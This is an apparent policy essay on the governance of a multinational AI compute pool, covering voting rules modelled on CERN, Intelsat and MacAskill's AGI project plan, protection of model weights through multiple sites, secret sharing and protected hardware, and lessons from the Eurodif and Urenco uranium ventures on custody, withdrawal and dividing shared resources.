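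CERN's Finance Committee, which advises the Council, counts votes on the budget by contribution as well as by country. A budget recommendation needs the usual two thirds of countries, but its supporters must also pay at least 70 percent of the contributions of the members present, and 51 percent of all contributions (CERN, 2022). Abstentions count as votes against. If every country attends, none can block the budget alone, but Germany can do so together with the United Kingdom, France or Italy. According to a draft Council resolution by CERN, the count by contribution is meant to ensure that financial decisions have enough support from those who pay. The Council later extended a 51 percent requirement to most of the committee's other business, though not to individual contracts.

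Even so, the large contributors do not have a permanent veto. If the committee withholds its recommendation, the proposal goes back for changes or further consideration. If the committee withholds it a second time, the Council may vote anyway, again with one vote per country (CERN, 2023). Germany and its partners can therefore force a delay and a new negotiation.

At CERN, two thirds of all members, or 17 of the 25, must approve a new programme, such as another accelerator. Nine members can therefore block one, even the nine smallest, which together pay less than 6 percent of the contributions. But members pay only for the programmes they join, and they generally can't vote on the others. A compute pool could similarly let only the members that contribute allowances or money to a training run vote on it. CERN also suspends the vote of a member whose unpaid contributions exceed the total it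 owes for the current and previous years.

India's position should worry any country that hopes to join a pool as a lower-ranked partner. As an associate member, India pays more than 11 of the 25 full members do but has no formal vote. Existing full members must agree unanimously to admit a new one, so any of them could block an applicant.

CERN's members can probably accept being outvoted because they lose little when it happens. The CERN Convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. If the other members outvote Germany on an experiment, German physicists can still read the findings. Members of a compute pool have no such assurance, because the majority might decide to keep the model from them or give it values they reject.

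### How the American share of Intelsat shrank

Intelsat, which launched its first communications satellite in 1965, linked votes to investment and use. The United States could have built a global satellite system alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries, and expected that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a system for rich countries. The United States negotiated with a small group of allies and kept the United Nations out of the talks, partly because developing countries were likely to insist on equal votes.

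Under the interim agreement of 1964, each member's quota determined both its votes and its part of the costs, which the members estimated at $200 million in total. Negotiators based the quotas on forecasts of international telephone traffic. The annex to the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the United States 61.0 percent, the United Kingdom 8.4, and France and Germany 6.1 each. (Forethought puts the American share at 60.1 percent, but the quotas in the annex add up to 100 only with 61.0.)

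The agreement allowed later members a combined quota of at most 17 percent and reduced the other members' quotas in proportion. The American quota of 61.0 percent could therefore never fall below 50.6 percent (61.0 × 0.83). The United States could make ordinary decisions alone, which gave it a Shapley-Shubik power index of 1 and its allies 0.

For fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, the supporters' votes had to exceed the largest member's by at least 12.5. The United States had to agree, but it also needed allies. At the original quotas, Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 votes between them, so at least one European member had to support the proposal as well. If the committee hadn't decided within 60 days, the margin on some of these matters fell to 8.5, and the three countries' votes were just enough. The United States had insisted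 on including them in the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe.

The Europeans accepted these terms partly because the agreement was temporary. It obliged the United States to convene a conference on permanent arrangements, and all sides expected the American technological lead to shrink by then. The next table compares the two sets of rules. The voting rules in the second column come from *Article IX*, a copy of the relevant part of the 1971 agreement on the website of JAXA, Japan's space agency.

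| | Interim, from 1964 | Permanent, from 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of votes | Investment quotas from traffic forecasts | Investment shares from actual use |
| American votes | 61.0%, with a floor of 50.6% | At most 40% |
| Important decisions | The largest member's votes plus 12.5, or in some cases 8.5 after 60 days | Four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all governors but three |
| Manager | COMSAT, an American company | Intelsat itself, after a transition until 1979 |

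Each governor represented one large member or a group of smaller ones. The agreement aimed for about twenty governors, plus up to five for regional groups of small members. If a governor was entitled to more than 40 percent of the votes, the excess was divided equally among the other governors. If the United States had been entitled to 50 percent on a board of twenty, each of the other nineteen governors would have gained about half a percentage point, which would have increased a 1.5 percent share by about a third.

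With 40 percent of the votes, the United States could still prevent a two-thirds majority. But a decision could also pass if all but three governors supported it, regardless of their voting weight, so the United States needed three other governors to join it in blocking a proposal. This second route protects against a dominant member, and a compute pool could easily adopt it.

By 1996 the American share had dropped to 19 percent, still the largest among the 139 members, according to *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Intelsat typically worked by consensus, and Forethought says the interim committee also made most decisions unanimously. The formal rules probably still influenced these decisions, because members consider how a vote would turn out when they negotiate. Some owners complained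 in the 1990s that Intelsat decided too slowly to keep up with new technology, and its members privatised it in 2001.

A pool could recalculate votes regularly, as Intelsat did, for instance from the allowances that members commit each year. Temporary rules that members renegotiate later are riskier. In Intelsat, the United States gave up long-term influence in exchange for control over the first big choices, which it cared about most, such as which type of satellite to build. The early choices in an AI project might be even harder to reverse, so a poor country that accepts a weak vote now in return for a promise of renegotiation may find that the important decisions have already been made.

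### MacAskill's plan for a US-led project

In January 2026, Forethought published a plan by the philosopher William MacAskill for an international project to build AGI, modeled on Intelsat. The plan includes a draft treaty. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to chip production. Members' votes would be based on their share of ownership in the project.

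| Holder | Equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Other buyers, in stages | 23% | Countries yes, companies no |

A country is in good standing if it doesn't train very large models without the project's permission and doesn't attack members. Such countries would receive the reserved 10 percent free of charge, half of it in equal parts and half by population. If all 193 members of the United Nations qualified, India would get

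5% / 193 + 5% × 0.178 = 0.9%.

India has almost 18 percent of the world's people, and its share of the equity would be about a twentieth of that. It could buy more, but then its votes would depend on its wealth.

Even the 0.9 percent may carry no vote. The plan makes votes proportional to equity, but it lists influence over decisions only as a benefit for members, and many countries in good standing would not be members. A board seat requires more than 1 percent of the investment, and free equity presumably doesn't count toward that.

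This ambiguity affects the United States even more than it does India. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States has alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes, and how close the United States comes to that threshold depends on how much of the other equity carries voting rights.

| Equity that votes | American share of the votes | Further equity needed for two thirds |
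|---|---|---|
| All 100 points | 52% | 14.7 points |
| All except the reserved 10 | 58% | 8 points |
| All except the 23 for sale | 68% | None |
| Only the founders' 67 | 78% | None |

The cases in the last two rows are quite possible. The 23 points carry no votes if companies buy them, and presumably none until someone buys them. So the United States alone might hold two thirds of the votes in the project's first years, when the members would choose a developer and the constraints on the model's values.

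In MacAskill's summary, a major decision also needs the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States would then need the support of five of the other eight, and any four founders could block a decision. But the draft treaty omits this condition and requires only two thirds of the votes, so a government that relied on the summary and signed the draft could lose its main protection. MacAskill would also split the encrypted model weights among the founders and give them means of disabling the data centres, but these physical checks don't give anyone a vote.

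The other countries fare best if all 100 points vote and many small holders share the 48 that the United States does not hold. The United States is then pivotal in a major decision unless it joins before others with 14.7 points have done so, which happens in 31 percent of the possible joining orders. Its power is therefore about 0.69, leaving aside the founders' condition. It would also have a veto, because the others could not reach two thirds without it.

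MacAskill defends the American majority by arguing that the United States would not join on worse terms. It leads in AI and would probably dominate the field anyway, through its companies or a national project. Its partners would provide money, talent and a secure supply of chips, and in return would get real influence over the largest decisions. A small group can also agree faster.

He calls the plan's membership "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but a footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* says that it might still be the best feasible option if the United States would not accept less influence. The footnotes also say that he has become more hesitant about the idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems safe.

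The feasibility argument is plausible today, when nobody needs a foreign country's permission to train, but it is much weaker under per-capita allowances. The nine founders have about 9 percent of the world's people, so at N = 10 they could not do even one run together. India would have the allowance they lacked, and would have little reason to accept 0.9 percent of the equity and perhaps no vote. The United States would still have most of the chips and the best developers, which would justify a large weight in decisions about money but no longer a majority on everything.

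### Which decisions need more than a majority

MacAskill's list of major decisions includes deployment, the release of model weights, constraints on the model's values, the choice of developer and changes to the treaty, but not the start of a training run. A policy on safe scaling, which would also need two thirds of the votes, might restrict when a run can start, but the United States could order a run alone if it complied with that policy.

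A compute pool should require a high voting threshold to start a training run, because the run permanently uses up members' allowances and some members may have joined partly to have a say in whether it happens. If the vote fails, members should get their allowances back early enough to sell them or use them elsewhere before they expire.

Releasing the weights needs an even higher threshold, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. So does choosing the model's values, because they affect everyone who uses it, including those who lost the vote. A pool could also settle some of these questions in its founding treaty. MacAskill suggests a ban on making the model loyal to any single country or person. If only a unanimous vote could change such a ban, a temporary majority couldn't remove it.

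Who benefits from deadlock depends on what happens when a vote fails, as well as on the threshold. At CERN, an applicant stays out unless every member agrees to admit it. In MacAskill's plan, excluding a country that offers the money and accepts the rules is a major decision, so the applicant gets in unless two thirds of the votes are against it. A pool with a duty to admit newcomers should use MacAskill's rule.

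The next table is one possible set of rules for the five-country pool.

| Decision | Votes needed | If the vote fails |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts, staff and yearly budget | Majority of shares and of money | Last year's budget continues |
| Starting a run | Two thirds of shares and a majority of money | Members take back their allowances |
| Pausing a run for 30 days | One third of shares | The run continues |
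| Changing the model's values | Two thirds of shares and four of five countries | The previous values stay |
| Releasing the weights | Four of five countries, including all hosts of data centres | The weights stay secret |

The low threshold for a pause follows from the high one for a start. If a run needs two thirds of the votes to begin, a group with more than a third can prevent it. The same group should be able to pause the run if test results are alarming, since otherwise its consent would matter only at the start. No member could do this alone, because a third of the shares is 3.53 percent of the cap and even A has only 3.4 percent. The 30-day limit makes it harder for a minority to use pauses for blackmail, provided the rules also prevent it from ordering consecutive pauses.

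Intelsat's method of lowering the threshold after 60 days works well for budgets and contracts, where any decision may be better than none. It would be a mistake to use it for decisions to release weights or change the model's values, because a majority could get its way by waiting.

High thresholds make it harder to start a run. With two thirds of shares and a majority of money required, only 7 of the 32 combinations in the five-country pool could start one, and the pool could do without D, which pays most, only if the other four all agreed. If the members argued past the end of the year, they could lose permission for two runs. A pool racing unregulated rivals might fall too far behind as a result. Under a global cap, the rivals have limits too, so losing a year does less harm, and members can reduce the harm further by agreeing on a date after which they may sell their allowances. A country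 outvoted by the others on the release of a dangerous model has no comparable remedy.

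## Holding the data centres and the model weights

The country that hosts a pool's data centres can copy the model even if the members vote four to one to keep it secret. Its police can enter the data centre, its courts can order the staff to hand over passwords, and its grid supplies the electricity. Nuclear experts worry about the same problem in jointly owned plants and call it "breakout". *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), a report by an expert group convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a host that expels the foreign staff, withdraws from the treaty and runs the plant alone.

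AI chips last only about four years, so a seized data centre soon loses its value. Theft of the weights is a bigger worry. A model of 100 billion weights takes up 200 GB, which fits on a portable drive, and the other members might never learn that a copy exists. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that dozens to low hundreds of closely connected chips are enough to run a model efficiently, while large-scale training links thousands. Because the global cap doesn't cover inference, a host that only ran a stolen model would not exceed its allowance.

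### Several sites and several switches

The simplest safeguard is to put the chips in several countries. Suppose a run needs 12,000 H100s for 100 days and five members host 2,400 each. A host that seized its own site would need 500 days to do the same run alone. MacAskill's plan for a US-led project, which Forethought published, puts half of the machines in the United States. The United States could then finish such a run alone in 200 days. MacAskill accepts this because it makes the project more attractive to the United States, where electricity is also generally cheaper.

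Spreading the chips across countries makes it harder for a host to train the next model alone, but it does not protect the current one. The low-communication training methods that make distant sites practical put a complete copy of the weights at each site, so a project with sites in five countries gives five governments the opportunity to take a copy.

MacAskill would also give the leaders of all founding members access to kill switches for the data centres, in case the United States tried to take them over. If a switch works by sending the chips a signal to stop, the host can block it by cutting the network connection first. Licences that expire are harder to evade, because a host that cut the connection could not receive new ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes digital licences that unlock a chip for a set amount of work, after which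 the chip shuts down or slows until the operator obtains a new licence.

The most detailed design for such a chip comes from an engineer named Petrie, as Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Thousands of small security blocks, spread across the chip, would each control a circuit that the chip can't work without. Ten thousand of them would use less than 1 percent of an H100's transistors. No chip with these blocks exists yet.

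The members also have to decide who may use the switch. If any one of them could stop the machines, a country with a tiny share could interrupt a run to extract better terms. Requiring unanimous agreement wouldn't work either, because the host would refuse. A reasonable rule for the five-country pool would let any two members other than the host withhold the next licence.

### A key that six of nine members can rebuild

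A switch cannot delete a copy that is already running on other machines. The members can make copies useless by encrypting the weights and dividing the key among themselves. MacAskill suggests that two thirds of the nine founders (any six) should have to agree before anyone can decrypt the model, if this is technically feasible.

The mathematics has been available since 1979, when the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method called secret sharing. It is easiest to see with three countries, any two of which should be able to recover a secret number, say 7. Someone picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line

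y = 7 + 3x.

The first country receives the line's height at x = 1, which is 10. The second receives the height at x = 2, which is 13, and the third the height at x = 3, which is 16. Any two countries can draw the line through their points and read off the secret, which is the line's height at x = 0, or 7. A country with only one point can draw a line from it to any possible secret, so it learns nothing about the secret from its point.

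For six of nine, a curve with five random coefficients replaces the line:

f(x) = K + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵,

where K is the key. The nine founders receive f(1) to f(9). Six points determine the curve and therefore K. With five points, exactly one curve fits for every possible value of K, so five founders who combine their shares know no more about the key than an outsider does. (Real systems calculate with remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes every value of K equally likely.)

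Every founder can keep a copy of the encrypted file, so no single government can destroy the model. The founders can lose three of the nine key shares and still open the file. If four are lost, or four governments refuse to use theirs, it stays closed for good. The key shares also don't have to be divided in the same proportions as the votes. In MacAskill's project, the United States would have 52 percent of the equity but only one key share. It would need five partners to open the weights, and six of the other eight founders could open them without it.

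But anyone who generates the key on an ordinary computer sees all of it, so the members would need to generate it jointly or in a device that they had all inspected.

### What the operator can see

A computer normally has to decrypt a model's weights into its chips' memory to use them, and whoever controls the machine can then try to copy them. The risk is greater during training, when the weights change at every step and stay readable for months. Splitting the key therefore protects a stored model well but gives almost no protection while the model is being trained or used. It also can't limit what members do with the weights after decrypting them. If six founders agree to run the model for hospitals, the operator gets the same readable weights it would need to run the model for an army.

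One way around this is to never keep the whole model in one place. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) proposed giving each party a different part of the weights, so that they can run the model only together. They tested how much additional training a cheater with all the training data would need to replace the missing part. The amount depended less on how many weights were missing than on their type and position in the network. Giving each of five treaty members a fifth of the weights would therefore not protect them equally.

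Their experiments used image recognition and video games, with models far smaller than current frontier models. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) found little further work on the idea and still called for proofs of concept. Splitting the model would also force the sites to exchange data for every word it produces, and would rule out training methods that put a full copy at each site.

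Protected hardware is the more promising route. Some chips, including the H100, have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The chip can prove to outsiders which program is running there. Members could release the key to the weights only to chips that prove they are running the agreed program, and the weights would never be readable outside those chips.

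Ansari thinks this is not ready for the purpose. Relying on an earlier paper, Ansari reports that the protection on AI chips did not yet extend to jobs using many of them at once. Nvidia planned to add this in a later generation, so newer chips may already do better. But the host has physical access to the chips. Researchers have repeatedly broken into Intel's version of such an environment, and an attacker can sometimes infer secrets from a chip's power use or timing.

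Ansari argues that governance hardware can be breakable as long as a break-in leaves traces, much as nuclear inspectors rely on seals. That is a good standard for counting FLOP, where the authority can punish a violation afterwards, but it is too weak for weights, because the other members can't get a copied model back. A seal that protects weights must erase the keys when someone tampers with it. One design does this by permanently burning out tiny fuses in the chip, but its designers expect that a high standard of physical security could take several years.

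### Approval before a run starts

The last safeguard would stop the machines from starting a run the members have not approved. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests modifying AI chips so that they begin a job only after all parties have signed it cryptographically. It compares this to nuclear weapon locks that more than one authorised person must open, and calls the idea speculative. Other versions would require only a majority of governments to sign.

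Members could approve the run in stages, since a single approval at the start would not protect them if the host seized the site the next day. If each signature unlocked 5 × 10^24 FLOP of a 10^26 FLOP run, they would sign twenty times in 100 days, and a host that broke away would get at most five more days of training. The drawback is that an absent minister could stop the run. At $3 per chip-hour, 12,000 idle chips cost about $860,000 a day, so the pool should collect each signature well before the compute unlocked by the previous one runs out.

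The next table gives Ansari's ratings of the relevant technologies as of April 2026. The scale runs from "currently deployable" through "near-term" and "requires R&D" to "speculative".

| Safeguard | What it would do for a pool | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | Notice missing chips or unauthorised staff | Currently deployable |
| Checking a chip's location by signal delay | Reveal that a host has moved the chips | Near-term |
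| Counting FLOP on the chip | Show how much training has taken place | Requires R&D |
| Protected execution on AI chips | Keep the operator from reading the weights | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into chips | Make seized chips useless | Requires R&D |
| Signatures from several governments | Prevent unapproved runs | Speculative |

There is no prototype of the last one, and nobody has settled how to choose the signatories or what happens when one doesn't respond. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip FLOP counting would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough such chips to be in use. A pool could be quicker because it needs the feature only in its own chips, but it would have to persuade a manufacturer to build them.

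A pool that started today would have to rely mainly on inspectors, foreign staff in the control room and the use of several sites. These make a seizure obvious and more damaging to whoever attempts it, but can't prevent it. Governments have some experience with this from uranium enrichment.

### Iran's share in a French plant

Natural uranium contains too little of the isotope that most reactors need. Enrichment plants increase the proportion, but they can also produce material for bombs, so governments guard the technology closely. Several countries jointly financed Eurodif, a company whose only plant was in France. The French kept the technology, and each partner could buy output in proportion to its investment.

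Iran paid for fuel and never received any, as is often said, but the order of events matters.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1973 | Eurodif is founded |
| February 1975 | Iran agrees to lend the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion and to take 40 percent of Sofidif, a company that holds 25 percent of Eurodif |
| July 1977 | Iran agrees to lend Eurodif another 943 million francs |
| Early 1979 | After the revolution, Iran stops ordering enrichment and suspends its payments |
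| June and July 1979 | The new government abandons the nuclear programme and cancels the agreements |
| April 1985 | Arbitrators uphold Sofidif's claim for compensation |
| November 1986 | France repays $330 million of the loan |
| December 1986 | A Paris court annuls the arbitrators' award |
| March 1989 | France's highest civil court lets the companies keep Iran's money frozen |
| End of 1991 | France and Iran settle |

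The contracts and the cancellation appear in the judgments of the Paris Court of Appeal (1986) and of the French Court of Cassation in *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (1989). The figure of $330 million for the repayment comes from Iran's state news agency, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). Accounts differ on details. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* dates the loan to 1974, the year of the first cooperation agreement. It also describes a 1977 payment of $180 million for future enrichment, which is probably what the Paris court calls a second loan.

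Iran held 40 percent of a 25 percent stake in Eurodif, or 10 percent of the company, with a right to 10 percent of the uranium. After Iran cancelled, Eurodif and Sofidif claimed compensation and asked a French court to freeze what France still owed Iran on the loan. The court provisionally froze nine billion francs. Iran argued that a foreign state's money is immune from seizure, but eventually lost because the loan had paid for a commercial activity. In 1986, French officials hoped that settling the dispute would lead Iran to help free French hostages in Lebanon, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hope for hostages in settlement of Iranian loan*.

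Iran received $1.6 billion in all for the original loan and interest. (MEES's *Iran Ordered to Pay Three French Companies $700mn in Nuclear Dispute* (1991) reports a separate award of about $716 million against Iran over a cancelled power station.) By the time of the settlement, Iran had changed its mind and wanted the uranium. France refused, saying the contract had expired in 1990. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) later said that the 1991 agreements gave Iran no access to the technology or right to the uranium. Iran still held its 40 percent of Sofidif, but France was blocking the dividends because of United Nations sanctions.

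Iran stopped keeping its side of the contract before France cut it off, and the plant's other owners lost a customer they had built for. But when Iran wanted to return, owning a tenth of the company gave it no way to obtain any uranium, because the plant, the technology and the courts were all French. Iran has since used the episode to argue that it must enrich uranium itself. A member that pays for a data centre abroad and later loses access to the model would probably draw a similar conclusion and start a national project.

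### How Urenco divides sites and technology

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands chose a different arrangement for Urenco, which enriches uranium in gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the isotopes. Their 1970 Treaty of Almelo, published as *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1971), gives the three countries the right to equal stakes. A Joint Committee with one representative from each country decides unanimously on the location of major plants, equipment exports and technology transfers to outsiders. No member may use centrifuges commercially outside the partnership. A member that wants to start a new research programme for commercial use must first offer it to the joint company, which has four months to accept.

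The British and Dutch governments each hold a third of Urenco, and two German utilities together hold the remaining third, according to Urenco's *Governance*. The Joint Committee stays out of daily operations. Before Urenco could build in the United States and share its centrifuge business with a French firm, the United States and France had to accept the Almelo rules in new treaties.

Urenco had plants in all three founding countries by 2005, but it had taken decades to integrate them. The partners had already invested in their own centrifuges, and from 1974 each continued to develop its own. They first financed every plant in equal shares, then had the host country finance two thirds, and later 90 percent. They returned to a single owner only after that. From 1993, Urenco concentrated plant design in Britain, centrifuge manufacture in the Netherlands and research in Germany. The IAEA's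 experts thought a country that left could keep its existing plant running but would find it hard to make new centrifuges.

A compute pool could divide its work in a similar way, with the training data in one country, the reinforcement learning in another and the safety tests in a third. A host that broke away would struggle to build the next model. The protection is weaker than Urenco's because the host would still have the current model, which doesn't wear out or need spare parts.

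The expert group compared the two companies and didn't favour either. It thought Urenco's model suited partners that already had the technology, and Eurodif's suited partners that did not, since sharing ownership of the French plant didn't spread secret technology. But Eurodif's other shareholders had to rely on France's confidential assessment when the company considered new technology. Members that join a compute pool to influence how developers build a model would find that hard to accept, because they would be voting on test results they couldn't check.

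The group concluded that multinational plants carry the same breakout risk as national ones but offer better protection if the staff is international and the partners' activities are intertwined. Expelling foreign engineers would at least warn other countries. The group also suggested that hosts could give up their right to leave the nuclear treaty, or promise to return equipment they had obtained through the joint plant.

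The group also wanted partners to be able to count on their supply. It noted that assured supply and protection against misuse are each hard to achieve fully, and harder to achieve together, but thought that multinational arrangements could be a way to do both. An effective guarantee would also need a back-up supplier. The group's proposals ranged from long-term contracts and a fuel bank under the IAEA to joint ownership of existing and new plants. A compute pool can arrange a back-up more cheaply than a nuclear project can. Its members could store the encrypted weights in several countries and contract a second operator to run the model if the host stopped serving them. Unlike a fuel bank, a stored model would not run out however many users it served, although it would gradually fall behind the frontier.

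### More members and more routes for theft

Urenco also suffered one of the most damaging thefts of nuclear technology. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began work in 1972 at a subcontractor of the Dutch partner. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) recounts that within a week he was visiting the plant at Almelo without clearance. In late 1974 he spent 16 days there translating German centrifuge designs without supervision. A year later he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and the contact details of nearly 100 suppliers. Pakistan first enriched uranium in 1978, using machines based on one of the German designs, and Khan's network later supplied Iran and Libya.

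The treaty partners were supposed to approve any outsider's access to such secrets. Nonproarchive's *Part 1* (2021), which summarises a British government file on the affair, reports that nobody informed the joint body about Khan, and that a Dutch security officer had to retire as a result. Germany lost its designs through a subcontractor in another country. Each member of a compute pool would similarly depend on the security of its most careless partner.

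Forethought says a disadvantage of an international project is that involving more actors could make information security harder. Belfield would require an allied cluster to withstand espionage by states. The usual reply is that a government with sole custody can use the model against the others whenever it likes, without having to steal anything, and that shared custody prevents this.

Both arguments are right, but one concerns readable weights and the other concerns shares of a key. The risk of theft grows with the number of sites where the weights are readable. If thieves have a 2 percent chance each year of succeeding at any one site, independently of the others, the chance of losing the model is 2 percent with one site, about 10 percent with five and 17 percent with nine. Splitting a key among nine founders, so that six shares are needed to use it, lowers the risk. If thieves have the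 same 2 percent chance of stealing any one share, their chance of getting six in a year is about one in 200 million. Real thefts aren't independent, since one flaw may affect every member's computers, but the difference is still very large.

A pool should therefore split the key among many governments and keep readable weights in very few places. Two or three sites would probably be a good compromise. A single host could stop the pool completely, while nine sites would all have to be guarded to the same standard as the best-guarded one. Members without a site could send staff to the others, but only people vetted by all the governments. This protects the pool better from thieves than from its hosts, who remain the biggest danger until protected hardware works.

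### Leaving and expulsion

The Treaty of Almelo didn't let members leave in its first ten years. After that, a member may withdraw with one year's notice, and the partners must promptly negotiate the consequences. The duties to protect secrets and prevent weapons use continue after withdrawal. A compute pool should keep the notice period and the continuing duties, but a ten-year ban on leaving is too long when chips last four years. The pool should also agree in advance how to divide property, because the member holding the machines would have the advantage in later negotiations.

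A departing member could ask for its allowance, its money or a copy of the model. The table shows the likely effects.

| The member leaves with | Effect on security | Effect on the incentive to stay |
|---|---|---|
| Its future allowance | None on the weights | Weak, since it can join a rival pool |
| Its money, in instalments | None | Moderate, since it loses access to the model |
| The use of the model for two years | Small, if it runs on the pool's machines | Moderate, since the model falls behind |
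| A full copy of the weights | Large, with one more place to guard | Very weak just after a successful run |
| Nothing | None directly, but it may steal a copy first | Strong, though fewer countries will join |

A departing country should always get its unused allowance back, because the treaty gave it to the country, not the pool. If the country had promised the allowance to the pool for several years, it should pay the cost of a replacement. In the five-country pool, E's departure leaves the others 0.1 percent of the cap short of a second run. At the illustrative price of $1 billion per run, they could buy that amount for $20 million. If someone is willing to sell, charging E for the whole lost run would be unfair. If nobody is, the pool could fairly charge E much more than $20 million.

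The pool could repay a departing member its share of the equipment's remaining value. If D had paid 45 percent of the $3 billion cost of 100,000 chips and left after two years of their four-year life, it would receive $675 million. The pool would need to spread this payment over the remaining two years, or it might have to sell chips in the middle of a training run. It should keep the funds in a country that hosts none of its sites, so that a host's courts can't freeze them as French courts froze Iran's.

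A pool should have one arbitration clause that every member, operator and supplier signs, with the tribunal outside any host state. Some of Eurodif's contracts provided for arbitration in Geneva and others in Paris, and no agreement covered all the parties. The Paris court annulled the 1985 award largely because the arbitrators had treated separate contracts as a whole and ruled on compensation without first settling which disputes they could decide, so the parties had to start again more than eleven years after signing the main contracts.

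The pool would do better to offer departing members time-limited use of a model than a copy of its weights. A copy is the hardest request to refuse, because the member helped to pay for the weights. But if every departing member received one, each member would do best to leave right after a successful training run, and every departure would create another readable copy outside the pool's control. An exception makes sense for older models that the pool already lets members run at home.

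Expulsion needs stricter rules, or a majority could throw out a partner to keep the partner's money. The treaty should reserve expulsion for serious breaches, and the accused member can't have a veto over it. An expelled member should lose its access and vote at once but get its money back, minus the cost of any damage that the arbitrators find it caused.

The pool must also replace the encryption key when a member leaves. A country that has left still has its share of the old key and perhaps the encrypted file, so it needs help from only five of the remaining eight members to open an old model. The others should encrypt the weights again with a new key, divide that key among themselves and destroy the old shares. They have to do this before the departure takes effect, because if four of nine founders left together and took their shares with them, the remaining five could not open their own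 model.

Expelling a host is harder than expelling another member, because the host keeps the data centre. The other members can move the work to another site and, if the chips need licences to keep running, refuse to renew those licences. They can also ask inspectors to watch the host erase the weights, but inspectors cannot prove that it has no other copy. The best protection is a deposit that each host places with a neutral country before construction starts and forfeits if it seizes the site. The deposit would be at least as large as the partners' investment in the site. A government might still seize the site if it expected the model to give it a decisive advantage over every other country.

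## Dividing computing time, models and income

Every member of a pool can use the same finished model, but an hour of computing time or a dollar of profit can go to only one of them. Members can therefore all have full access to the model and bargain only over how to divide computing time and profit.

| What the pool has | Can every member have all of it? | What giving it away uses up |
|---|---|---|
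| Computing time | No | Chip hours that another member could have used |
| Use of the model | Almost | A little chip time and electricity for each answer |
| Model weights | Yes | Nothing, though each readable copy adds a risk of theft |
| Know-how and patents | Yes | Only the lead over competitors |
| Contracts and jobs | No | Work that another member's companies could have done |
| Profit | No | Money |

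*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) makes a similar distinction for training data. Copying a dataset leaves the original intact, but hosting, documenting and maintaining it takes machines and labour. The paper builds on the work of Elinor Ostrom, who studied how fishing communities and irrigation districts manage shared resources over long periods. One of her principles is that what members may take should match what they must contribute. The arrangement tends to break down if some members take without contributing.

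That principle suits chip time and profit, but not use of the model. If A and B kept a poor partner from using the model, they would save a little chip time and perhaps gain a paying customer, but the partner might lose the only good model it has. A pool should therefore give every member full use of the model, whatever that member contributed.

### One scale for unlike contributions

To divide the rest by contribution, the pool has to compare permission, chips, money, staff and electricity. Physicists have a good method for comparing computers. The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid links computing centres in many countries to process data from CERN's largest particle collider. The countries pledge capacity on very different machines, so the grid uses a benchmark called HEPScore to express that capacity in a common unit. HEPScore runs real programs from physics experiments on each machine and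 compares the speeds with those of a reference machine.

*FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), a study of how Britain should share its research computers, recommends the HEPScore benchmark as the template for a national exchange rate. Repeated HEPScore measurements agree to better than 1 percent, even across the two main families of processor. In the United States, the ACCESS programme already gives researchers credits to spend on different machines at rates based on benchmarks.

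HEPScore combines the results in a geometric mean. If a machine runs n programs at r₁, r₂, … r_n times the reference speed, its relative score is

(r₁ × r₂ × … × r_n)^(1/n).

An AI pool could compare each chip's speed with the H100's in pre-training, reinforcement learning and answering questions. A chip that ran at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 of the H100's speed would score 0.71, the geometric mean. A member that lent 1,000 of these chips for 100 days would earn credit for about 71,000 H100-days. The choice of tests matters because, if the pool mostly needed reinforcement learning, the same loan would be worth closer to 50,000 H100-days.

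The pool should also credit members for work done rather than hours offered. Zachariadis and colleagues found that British computing centres almost always charge users for the time they reserve, whether or not their programs do useful work in it. This encourages users to reserve more time than they need. Similarly, a pool that credited hours offered would reward members for contributing chips that sat idle.

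A benchmark measures only a machine's speed. It doesn't show what permission to train is worth or how much the pool loses if the chips arrive a year late. Even for computing, one director told Zachariadis and colleagues that the amount of science a project produces has little to do with the number of units it receives.

Electricity is easy to price and matters less than one might expect. If each of 12,000 H100s draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, a run of 100 days uses about 40 gigawatt-hours. That costs $2 million at $50 per megawatt-hour and $6 million at $150, compared with almost $90 million to rent the chips. A host with cheap power deserves some credit for it, but not a large share of the project. (A scarce grid connection may be worth more than the electricity itself.)

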